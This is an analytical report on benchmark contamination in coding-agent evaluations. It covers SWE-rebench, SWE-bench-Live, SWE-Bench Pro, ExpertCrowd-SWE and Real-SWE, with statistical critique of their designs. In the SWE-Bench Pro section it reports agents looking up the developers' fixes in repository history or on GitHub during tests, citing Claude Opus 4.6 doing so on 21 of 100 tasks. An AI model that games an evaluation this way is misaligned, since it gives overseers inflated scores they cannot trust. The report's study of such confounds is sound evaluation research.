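Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, using bugs that GPT-5.4-mini can't have memorised. They took 110 tasks from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that automatically collects recent issues. The tasks date from March 2026 and are newer than the model. The pass rate was 17.27% both with and without the disguise, although the agent took 8% more actions with it. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues and does not make the tasks harder to solve.

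The evidence for this is weak, because 17.27% of 110 tasks is only 19. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer tasks when the repositories were disguised. If that drop came entirely from added difficulty, the same proportional drop from 19 would be four or five tasks.

Scores can vary that much by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on all 500 Verified tasks. An agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 percentage points between runs, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. If 1.5 points is typical, the standard deviation on 110 tasks would be about 1.5 × √(500/110) = 3.2 points, or 3.5 tasks. If Chen and colleagues compared one ordinary run with an average of three disguised ones, the difference would have a standard deviation of about four tasks.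 A true loss of four or five tasks would then go unnoticed roughly one time in eight, and a smaller loss more often.

The control is evidence against a very large effect. A drop of 11.2 percentage points, as on Verified, would have eliminated 12 of the 19 successes, and the researchers would have noticed. But the drop on Verified was a quarter of the agent's successes there, and the same change would be unlikely to remove almost two thirds of its successes on another benchmark.

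A stronger model would make the control much more sensitive. SWE-rebench lists a 57.6% pass rate for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on its tasks from December 2025. At that rate, an agent would solve about 63 of 110 tasks. A 24% drop would mean 15 fewer solved tasks, well beyond what noise would explain.

Repeated runs would also help. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used only 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but ran each agent 20 times on every original repository and once on each of 20 altered versions. They made small changes that preserve behaviour, such as swapping the branches of an `if` statement, renaming local variables or adding code that never runs. Performance dropped by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

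These drops were, on average, larger on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified. In the OpenCode scaffold, for instance, agents lost 3.7 points on Pro and 1.9 on Verified. OpenAI had found less memorisation of Pro in its probe, so if the changes mainly disrupted memory, Verified should have had the larger drop. The comparison is rough because a few tasks account for much of the loss on Pro. Still, some of the changes clearly made the work harder. In one run, unused lines containing a keyword from the issue cluttered the agent's search results and misled it. Chen and colleagues added no such lines, but their invented names may have misled agents in a similar way.

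### Unfamiliar names and misleading names

A name like `LedgerSuite` is new to the model, but it also suggests accounting, and the code fetches database records. Other invented names are more accurate, such as `storage_engine` for a database folder, or `render_status_label`, which describes its method about as well as the original name did. The pass rates don't show how much of the drop came from misleading names.

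This matters for predicting performance on private code, where names are often new to the model but accurate. The company's billing system might check invoice numbers with a class called `InvoiceNumberValidator`. No model has seen that class, but any programmer can guess what it does. If agents failed in the disguised repositories because the names misled them, Chen and colleagues' results overstate how much the agents' performance would drop in the billing system.

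Misleading names in code can hurt a model's performance more than uninformative ones. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models short pieces of code with names similar to the originals, placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, or names borrowed from unrelated code. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative and then misleading, and the models' answers often shifted towards what the borrowed names suggested. They tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but newer ones can have a similar weakness. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed scrambled code.

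Removing informative names can also lower the performance of a model that has memorised nothing. In an example from *When Names Disappear* (2025), GPT-4o identified a program as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names. With uninformative names, GPT-4o only described the code line by line. A good experiment would therefore give agents the same bugs with accurate new names, meaningless names and misleading names. A drop in performance with accurate new names would be the best evidence that familiarity with the original code had helped.

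In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) partly disguised Java bugs by replacing names with synonyms and making small structural changes, such as turning one kind of loop into another. On Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of bugs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 77.3% to 72.4% and GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 61.9%. On GitBug-Java, a collection from 2023, neither model's rate fell.

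One would expect that pattern if familiarity helped on the older bugs. But the newer set included only 37 bugs that Claude could solve and 17 that GPT-4o could. The comparison also leaves out any bug that a model never solved in its original form, which favours the originals because a model may have solved some of them only by luck. The same bias applies to the newer set, though, and these two models showed no drop there.

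De Koning and colleagues also checked whether the losses were larger on more familiar code. For four open models, they measured how predictable the original file was to each model, since high predictability suggests that the model has seen the file before. All four lost the most on the most predictable fifth of the bugs. But for three of them, the losses grew again on the least predictable bugs, where memory is an unlikely explanation. The models also received the faulty function directly, so the experiment doesn't measure how much familiarity helps an agent find it. Chen and colleagues' agents spent most of their extra effort on that search.

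Tests with disguised repositories could also underestimate how much familiarity helps. An agent may still recognise Django from its structure, and a fix it remembers is still correct once it has worked out the new names. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) avoids this by changing the code so that remembered answers become wrong. This tests memory more strictly, but it no longer compares the same problem in two forms, because the correct answer has changed.

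### Whether the strongest agents lose as much

The models that Chen and colleagues tested are well behind the strongest ones. GPT 5.1 solved 44.6% of the original tasks using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with the same scaffold, according to the benchmarking company Vals AI. A stronger model may remember more about Django and so do worse when the repository is disguised, but it may also be better at finding its way around the code without that knowledge.

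Some results suggest that better agents lose less performance when repositories are disguised. DeepSeek had the highest original score of the four models and lost the smallest share of its successes. It also lost only about half a point out of 100 when Chen and colleagues asked the models questions about disguised repositories, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 4.6 points. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 started with the lowest pass rate and lost 53% of its successes, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Mahmud and colleagues found no stable ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop of any model in one combination of scaffold and benchmark and the smallest in another.

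Newer models can still be sensitive to how code is written. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on finding security flaws. Restructuring the code in ways developers often use, without changing its behaviour, lowered average success from 32.8% to 20.4%.

Zhu and colleagues first noticed the problem in the real histories of public projects, where an agent would find a flaw in one version and miss the same flaw in the next, after a small change that left the program's behaviour the same. Both versions were public, so a difference in familiarity is an unlikely explanation. If strong agents can fail after such a small change to code they may already know, some of the drop in performance on disguised repositories could also come from the change itself.

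## Tasks dated after a model's training

An evaluator can also leave a repository unchanged and use only bugs reported after the model's training ended, as Jimenez and colleagues proposed for SWE-bench. SWE-rebench works this way, and Chen and colleagues used recent tasks from it to check their disguise.

LiveCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark of programming-contest problems, was an early example. Its makers keep adding problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and divide them by whether they came out before or after each model's training cutoff (Kio 2024, *SWE-bench-secret*). A model that solves many more of the earlier problems may have seen them in training.

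Contest problems are easy to collect because each one is self-contained. A repository bug needs a working copy of the project as it stood when someone reported the bug, with matching versions of its dependencies. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) cite over 200 hours of manual work to set up an earlier collection from 11 repositories. A benchmark that needs new tasks every month can't rely on manual setup.

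### How SWE-rebench builds its tasks

*SWE-rebench*, from the cloud company Nebius, automated the process. It started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from over 30,000 repositories written mostly in Python. It kept the roughly 153,000 that developers had accepted and that resolved a single issue, changed both the tests and the code, and touched no more than 15 files.

A language model then reads each project's setup files and writes an installation recipe, which lists the Python version, the packages and the commands to run. If the installation or the tests crash, the model reads the error log and corrects the recipe. In 31% of the repositories, this produced a working recipe for at least one task. The pipeline then runs the tests with and without the developers' fix, much as in SWE-bench. About 14% of the tasks passed both installation and testing, leaving 21,336 tasks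 from 3,468 repositories.

The team trained a model on the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified to predict how hard each task is, how clear its issue is and how fair its tests are, rather than having people check these tasks one by one. The model is a weak substitute for the raters. On examples kept out of its training, it caught only 20% of the unclear issues and 42% of the tasks with poor tests.

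The benchmark uses a stricter selection, which at first contained 294 tasks from 169 repositories, all with issues from 2025. Each fix changes at most three files. The team also dropped tasks whose tests crash before the fix because the tests refer to something that doesn't exist yet. That rule would have excluded the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`.

Finally, the leaderboard shows a model's result in red if any of the tasks is older than the model's release. Using the release date rather than the stated training cutoff is cautious. For example, *Test of Time* (2025) lists a June 2024 cutoff for OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out in April 2025, so the rule treats about ten months of tasks as suspect even though they date from after the stated cutoff.

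### The same agents on old and fresh tasks

*SWE-rebench* tested seven open models in one scaffold on both Verified and its own tasks from March and April 2025. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with SWE-bench-Live (2025), which began with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, all based on bugs reported between January 2024 and April 2025. By June 2025, it had grown to 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories. An agent called RepoLaunch installs each project by trial and error, and it can download only package versions that existed at the time of the bug.

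| Model | Source of fresh tasks | Verified | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench-Live | 43.2% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | SWE-rebench | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | SWE-rebench | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SWE-rebench | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | SWE-rebench | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | SWE-rebench | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | SWE-rebench | 8.8% | 5.3% |
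| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | SWE-rebench | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Every model did worse on the fresh tasks, with relative drops of 18% to 55%. But the fresh tasks also tend to need bigger fixes. The median fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines in two files, while about 90% of the tasks in Verified belong to groups whose fixes average 14 lines or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fix changes fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix spans three or more files or over 100 lines. Much of its 24-point drop could therefore be due to the size of the fixes.

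Task size seems to explain less of the drop on SWE-rebench. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 28.6% of the single-file tasks from January to July 2025, still 11 points below its score on all of SWE-bench Verified. Unclear issue descriptions could account for some of the remaining drop, because the automatic check catches few of them.

The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 provide better evidence of memory, because both attempted the same tasks. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the fresh tasks. If it had improved by the same proportion on both, it would have gained almost 3 points on the fresh tasks. The shortfall of 3.4 points is about twice the standard error from repeated runs, so it suggests memory but could be chance. *SWE-rebench* describes it as a possible sign of contamination. DeepSeek may also have trained the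 newer version on similar tasks from the same projects, which would help on Verified even if the model had never seen the answers.

### New bugs in familiar projects

New bugs can come from projects the model already knows, such as Matplotlib. Zhang and colleagues' data allow a rough test of how much this familiarity helps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22.96% of the 216 SWE-bench-Live tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses, and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other projects.

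The difference of 4 points has a standard error of about 3, so it may be chance. It may also be an underestimate, because the SWE-bench projects average 223,000 lines of code and the others 68,000, and the agent generally did worse in larger repositories. The comparison doesn't measure how much an agent gains from knowing Django, which supplies almost half of Verified but none of these 216 tasks. They come mostly from Matplotlib, pylint, Sphinx and xarray.

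Zhang and colleagues also found that the pass rate stayed roughly level from early 2024 to early 2025, which they take to mean that newer issues aren't harder. The level pass rate also suggests that having seen an ordinary bug fix once doesn't help a model much, since it should otherwise have fallen for the newest issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so Anthropic could have trained it on many of the 2024 fixes but hardly any from the following months. Models may remember the fixes in Verified better, because those have been public for longer and people have republished them as part of a well-known benchmark.

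### The 2026 leaderboard

In February 2026, SWE-rebench used 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and GPT-5.2 second with 64.4%. Anthropic reported about 81% for Opus 4.6 on Verified, but with a different scaffold, so the gap of roughly 15 points is less reliable than those in the table. The technology site TheWinCentral later reported 58.9% for GPT-5.5 on SWE-rebench, and 62.7% when the model could reason for longer. By September, three newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored above 96% on Verified, according to Vals AI.

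Scores can change a lot from one month's tasks to the next. According to AI-Radar (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% on the 48 tasks from January and 65.3% on those from February. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, scored 37.9% on the January tasks and 58.5% on the February ones.

The method had changed along with the tasks. The SWE-rebench team had removed an 80-step limit and dropped a worked example from the prompt. For some tasks, it had also started giving agents the names and inputs of functions that the tests call, so that valid solutions would no longer fail because of a mismatched name. The score for Claude Code, which runs Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own scaffold, rose by only 5.5 points, from 52.9% to 58.4%. The changes to SWE-rebench's scaffold may therefore explain part of the larger increases.

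Chance could explain some of it too. With only 57 tasks, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of tasks alone. The leaderboard's error for Opus 4.6 is 0.66 points, but that reflects only how much the score varied when the team repeated the same tasks, so it is a poor guide to how the agent would do on next month's bugs.

### A secret list of public bugs

Kio's thesis at the University of Waterloo used recent tasks and kept them secret. Kio built 457 tasks from about 80,000 pull requests in three popular public repositories, with 312 tasks from one repository and 95 and 50 from the others. Researchers submit an agent, and Kio's system runs it and returns the results with the project names removed, so developers can't tune a scaffold to the tasks. The models could still have trained on the repositories and on any fix that was public before their cutoffs.

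Kio tested two agents, AutoCodeRover and SWE-Agent, on 58 of the tasks, both running GPT-4o. Half of the tasks dated from 2024, after the training cutoffs of most models at the time, and half from 2022 and 2023. AutoCodeRover solved two tasks (3.45%) and SWE-Agent one (1.72%). Their scores on public tasks were 19.00% and 18.33%. At those rates, each would have solved about 11 of the 58 tasks, so the drop is too large to be chance.

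Yet every solved task dated from 2024. If the agents had solved tasks from memory, they should have done better on the older ones. Kio suggests that the agents may have struggled with outdated conventions in older code. But 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024 came from one repository, and Kio chose all the older tasks from the other two, so the result could also be explained by the agents finding the first repository easier. Experienced developers had not yet reviewed the tasks, so some may have been unfair.

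### What a date leaves open

A task's date limits what a model can have learned about it in training, but an agent with web access can look up the fix. The SWE-rebench team turns off web search in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A third tool, Junie, has no such setting, so the team checked its runs by hand.

A stated cutoff also does not identify every document a model trained on, according to *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026). In that paper's test, GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% on questions from before the cutoff and 72.8% on later ones. The paper does not present this small gap as proof that the benchmark is free of contamination, because the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty.

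Later training can also change how much an earlier exposure matters. In an experiment in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers put five copies of a test set into a model's early training data and then continued with clean data. The model gained an advantage over an uncontaminated copy, but it faded. After both models were trained further on maths or coding, a gap of more than 2 points opened up in nearly every case. A comparison made before this further training could therefore show no effect of exposure, even though the finished model benefits from it.

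Tasks also stop being new as later models come out. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, so every February task on the leaderboard is older than the model. By late June, the SWE-rebench team had published 860 tasks, which *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes as monthly sets. Claude Fable 5.1, which has a June 2026 training cutoff, could have been trained on nearly all of them.

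### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Testing several models with different training cutoffs on the same dated tasks would deal with many of these problems. Suppose model A's training ends in December and model B's the following June. An evaluator tests both on bugs from November, which either model may have seen, and on bugs from March, which only B may have seen. A's pass rate falls from 50% to 38%, and B's from 60% to 56%. B's 4-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the March bugs are. A's drop is 8 points larger, and that difference is an estimate of how much exposure to the November bugs raised A's pass rate on them. If more models are tested, the extra drop should appear at later task dates for models with later cutoffs.

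The method assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same amount, which may not be true if B is much stronger. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) shows how much this matters in a study of 69 models. Only a few weak models were too old to have seen a set of school maths problems, and two ways of averaging the results gave effects in opposite directions. The paper found a stable effect, about seven times its standard error, only with a benchmark released midway through the range of the models' training cutoffs, so that models of similar ability had cutoffs before and after its release.

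The original *SWE-rebench* results allow a small version of this comparison. Four of the models came out in 2024, so they can't have seen the January 2025 tasks or the March and April 2025 tasks. All four scored 0.5 to 3.0 points higher on the later tasks, so those were probably no harder. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, as one would expect if it had seen the January tasks. But Llama 4 Maverick, released the same month, rose from 8.5% to 12.2%. GPT-4.1 also came out two days before o4-mini, so if its training cutoff is about as early as o4-mini's, the January tasks were new to it too.

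Larger studies of this kind have used questions rather than repositories, and their results differ. *Test of Time* tested eight models from four developers, with training cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025, on maths and physics questions from a 26-month period. It found no drop in performance after the models' cutoffs. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) also found no significant drop on weekly word puzzles, but it used December 2024 as the dividing date for every model, so it couldn't check whether performance fell after each model's own cutoff.

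*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) did find a drop. Across 208 questions about the outcomes of dated events, models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on those resolved before their own cutoffs. But harder questions at later dates would also produce this drop, whatever each model's cutoff. Exposure should also help more on such questions than on bugs, because a model that remembers the outcome has the whole answer, while an agent that remembers a fix still has to apply it.

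SWE-rebench's monthly tasks would suit a proper test with coding agents, but the leaderboard drops older models as new ones arrive. GPT-4.1, for example, has no score for February 2026. The test would require running the dropped models on the new tasks, choosing newer models of similar ability for comparison, and using the same scaffold version throughout.

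## Private codebases and tasks written by experts

A recent bug stays new only until developers train the next model, and it usually comes from a public project. An evaluator who wants the novelty to last longer can use code that was never public, or pay engineers to write tasks that nobody has solved before. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, included private code in SWE-Bench Pro, which it released in September 2025.

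### Copyleft licences and startup code

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Code | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open source, copyleft | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Open source, copyleft | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private, from startups | Scores only |

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the same terms. Deng and Da expected this to deter companies from training closed models on the code. But the code is as easy to download as Django's, and the licence won't deter a company that thinks it doesn't apply to training.

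The commercial part has a stronger safeguard, because model developers can't download the code. Scale got some of the code from startups that it had acquired or that its employees had founded, and bought the rest. These repositories should therefore be new to a model, while the public and held-out ones are new only if the licence kept developers from training on them.

Scale also tried to avoid other weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified. Every fix changes at least 10 lines, and the average fix changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. No repository supplies more than 100 tasks, so none can dominate the score as Django does on Verified. People rewrote each issue, listed the requirements that the tests check, and named any new functions the tests call.

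One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to make a web page for every book. Its import tool relies on Amazon and another database for details such as the author and page count, and the agent must add Google Books as a fallback. The requirements include a function called `stage_from_google_books` and a rule to skip any book for which Google returns more than one match. Without these requirements, a competent engineer might choose another name or take the first match and fail the tests.

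GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full description, but only 8.4% when Deng and Da left out the requirements and function names. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The code was the same in both conditions, so missing information can greatly lower scores even when the code is no less familiar to the model.

### The same models on public and commercial code

When Deng and Da's benchmark launched, models did worse on its commercial tasks than on its public ones. Scale has since tested newer models on both parts. The coding-tools company Morph copied the benchmark's leaderboards in September 2026, and they included four models that had used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold on both parts.

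| Model | Tested | Public | Commercial | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Launch | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Launch | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Later | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Later | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Later | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Later | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

All six models did worse on the commercial code. The two Claude models each dropped just under 5 points, which is small enough to be chance. The other four dropped more than the choice of individual tasks would easily explain.

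Some other pairs of leaderboard scores are misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% on the public part and 9.1% on the commercial part, but most of this 34-point difference probably comes from different run limits rather than unfamiliar code. At launch, when Scale limited agents to 50 turns and $2 per task, its public score was 17.6%. Scale later repeated the public runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. The commercial score probably dates from the original setup, as GPT-5's does.

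In the paper, Scale attributes the drop on commercial code to the greater complexity of company codebases, but in the launch announcement it concludes that models are less able to solve new problems in such codebases. The scores fit both explanations, because the commercial tasks differ from the public ones in both complexity and familiarity.

Agents may also have looked up some of the public fixes. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says an agent with a command line could search the project's saved history for the later fix or download the repaired code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own tests. Morph cites a report that Claude Opus 4.6, running in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, used the history on 21 of 100 tasks before the scaffold's maintainers addressed the problem. Scale hasn't said whether its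 leaderboard runs came before or after that.

An agent can download a fix only for public projects, so doing this could raise its score on public code relative to commercial code. The saved history could help on both parts if Scale left it in the commercial repositories too. In either case the agent finds the answer during the test, so the effect on its score doesn't come from what the model learned in training.

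### OpenAI recommends the benchmark, then withdraws its support

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its memory probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination on Pro than on Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit had found faults in many of the tasks.

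For the audit, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 possibly faulty tasks. Coding agents then examined these tasks in their repositories and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision on each one. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public part. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public part. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

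Many of the tests still required details that the descriptions didn't mention, despite Scale's added requirements. Some descriptions pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

A score of 80.3% leaves about 144 failed tasks. The engineers counted about 180 tasks whose main fault was something other than loose tests, so the agent must have passed at least 36 of them. The more conservative agent-assisted review gives a minimum of 26. The agent may have inferred what the tests required from nearby code, or the model may have remembered the developers' solution. SWE-bench Verified has the same ambiguity.

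Scale released a repaired version in September. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that Scale used engineers and automated audits to check all 731 public tasks, removed 89 and made specific repairs to 391 of the remaining 642. About two thirds of the original tasks were therefore repaired or removed, far more than OpenAI's 30%, although the repairs included smaller problems such as instructions without the standard template. The changes improve the grading, but Scale kept all the reference solutions, which models may already have seen.

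### Where a rise of 57 points could come from

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is partly due to changes in how agents were tested. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch, under the limits of 50 turns and $2. With its reasoning set to high, it scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in a later run with the looser limits, a gain of 16 points for the same model. The scaffold can matter even more. CAIS found that OpenAI's models scored higher in the company's own Codex tool than in a plain command-line scaffold, by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 points for GPT-5.

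If newer models scored higher mainly because of exposure to the public solutions, they should have improved much less on the commercial tasks, which use private code. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, the public score rose by 29.2 points and the commercial score by 29.3. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the public score rose by 35.8 points and the commercial score by 28.5. The difference of about 7 points for OpenAI's models could reflect exposure, but it is only about 1.6 standard errors.

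Most of the improvement in these models therefore carried over to code they had not seen. Looser limits and a new scaffold account for part of the improvement, but those changes presumably affected both parts of the benchmark. However, the comparison only covers scores up to about 60% on the public tasks. Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic reports 80.0%, had no commercial score on Scale's leaderboard in September. Memorization could have contributed more to the gain from 60% to 80% than to earlier gains.

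Training on similar tasks is harder to detect, because it could raise scores on both public and private code. Researchers can generate issue-resolution tasks from almost any repository and use them for training, and Deng and Da cite earlier work that did so. An agent trained this way may get better at finding the right file, running the tests and writing a patch. These skills help with bug fixes in a private repository, but they may help much less when the kind of task is also new.

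Scale's held-out tasks could reveal exposure to the public ones more directly. The 858 held-out problems are designed like the public ones and come from similar copyleft projects. Suppose an older model, tested before anyone could train on the benchmark, scores 25% on the public part and 24% on the held-out part. If a newer model scores 80% and 70%, the gap has grown from 1 point to 10, and exposure to the published tasks is a likely reason. Scale made the held-out part for this purpose but says its public leaderboards won't include the results. The comparison still wouldn't detect any advantage from knowing the projects themselves, since both parts use open-source code.

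### Commissioned tasks in public projects

In its July audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the freelance network Toptal, is one such benchmark. It has 100 tasks across 87 projects and 11 programming languages. An engineer who knew the code wrote each request and its solution. Engineers could not use bugs that someone had already fixed in public. Most of the project versions date from August or September 2026, and the makers hold back 76 of the tasks.

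The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines across four or five files. Agents work offline and can't read later versions of the project. Each grader checks a list of weighted requirements, most of them by running the code. The weights add up to 1, so an agent that meets requirements worth 0.8 normally scores 0.8. A task's author can mark a requirement as essential, and failing it caps the score, for example at 0.6. A few tasks have stricter conditions, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged, and breaking one reduces the score to zero.

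The makers also checked the graders more thoroughly than SWE-bench's original method did. The reference solution had to score exactly 1, and both the untouched repository and a change that only added a comment had to score 0. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution. This last check should reduce the risk that a grader accepts only the author's code, but the other 65 tasks had no alternative solution.

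Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, and three other models between 32% and 34%. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 5.5 met every requirement in only 26.6% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%.

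These scores alone can't show a novelty gap, partly because the makers chose 100 final tasks that were difficult for current models. Suppose experts write 300 tasks and an agent solves 240 of them. If the makers keep all 60 failures and only 40 of the successes, the agent's score falls from 80% to 40%, even though it is just as familiar with the code as before.

Second, nearly all the projects are public. The paper's title calls the codebases unfamiliar, but its limitations section acknowledges that models have probably trained on the code, and says the benchmark tests problem solving in "familiar-looking code". The requested changes are new, but the code around them may be familiar to the models. An evaluator can't tell from low scores on these changes how much worse the agents would do in a private billing system.

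Comparing ExpertCrowd-SWE with DeepSWE, another set of commissioned tasks, shows how much the choice and grading of tasks can matter. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks from 91 public repositories. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that the two leaders on ExpertCrowd-SWE, along with Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models scored between 32.5% and 67.3%, and DeepSeek's score was about 40 points lower than on DeepSWE. Both benchmarks use newly written changes to public code, so a difference in novelty is unlikely to explain the drop. The drop can't be attributed to difficulty alone, because the scaffolds also differ.

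Holding back 76 tasks may help detect later whether models have trained on the 24 published ones, because such models may improve more on those 24 than on the others. But the sample is small. Based on the spread of Opus 5.5's task scores, the difference between its averages on the two groups would have a standard error of about 5.6 points, so only a gap of 11 points or more would clearly stand out in a single comparison.

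### Ten tasks from company code

Real-SWE, released in September 2026, uses code that models are less likely to have seen. Specific Labs says in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) that it licensed private codebases from businesses with products in use, including an event-planning app with over 200,000 users and a financial service that processes bank statements. Eight models each attempted the benchmark's ten tasks eight times, mostly in their developers' own scaffolds.

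One task resembles the earlier invoice example but is far more involved. A service has been issuing invoices without tax, and the agent must make it charge the correct tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service that calculates it from the buyer's address, and others collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever method applies. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. It must also report the sale to the tax service once the customer has paid.

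Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate, 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. The eight attempts per task reduce the effect of luck within a task, but they don't make up for having only ten tasks. If every task were equally hard for Fable 5.1, the standard error of its score would be about 5 points. If it always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the standard error would be about 15 points. A different set of ten tasks could easily change the ranking.

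Specific Labs also has a commercial interest in the result. It licenses company code and builds tests from it, and low scores support its argument that tasks written by experts can't replace real company work. The scores could still be accurate, but outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair because the code is private.

Four of the models have scores on both Real-SWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE.

| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE, with partial credit | ExpertCrowd-SWE, runs with full credit | Real-SWE pass rate |
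|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 33.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 23.8% |

All four agents seem to do better on the public projects when partial credit is given, but they do better on the private code when only complete solutions count. Unfamiliar code doesn't make agents more capable, so differences in task difficulty, grading and scaffolds must have outweighed any effect of novelty.

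### A comparison that would isolate familiarity

Private code differs from public code in ways that could lower an agent's score. Unrecorded decisions, such as the format of an invoice, are probably more common in private code, because a company's engineers can ask a colleague, while open-source maintainers write documentation for strangers. Private code may also depend on complicated business rules or outside services, which would make it hard for anyone to change.

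These differences could be large enough to produce the gaps on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5's score on the public tasks fell 17.5 points when Deng and Da removed the extra requirements, more than any model in the earlier table lost on commercial code. Repositories also vary widely in difficulty. Every model scored below 10% on some public projects, while some models exceeded 50% on others. If pass rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across repositories, the average pass rates of groups of 11 and 18 repositories would differ by 10 points or more about one time in twelve by chance.

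To separate familiarity from these other causes, an evaluator could pair each private task with a public one that uses the same programming language and has a similar amount of code to search and change. The same people would write the descriptions and tests for both. Engineers from each project would write down any conventions or business rules that a newcomer needs. The evaluator would then give the tasks and notes to agents and to engineers who knew neither codebase.

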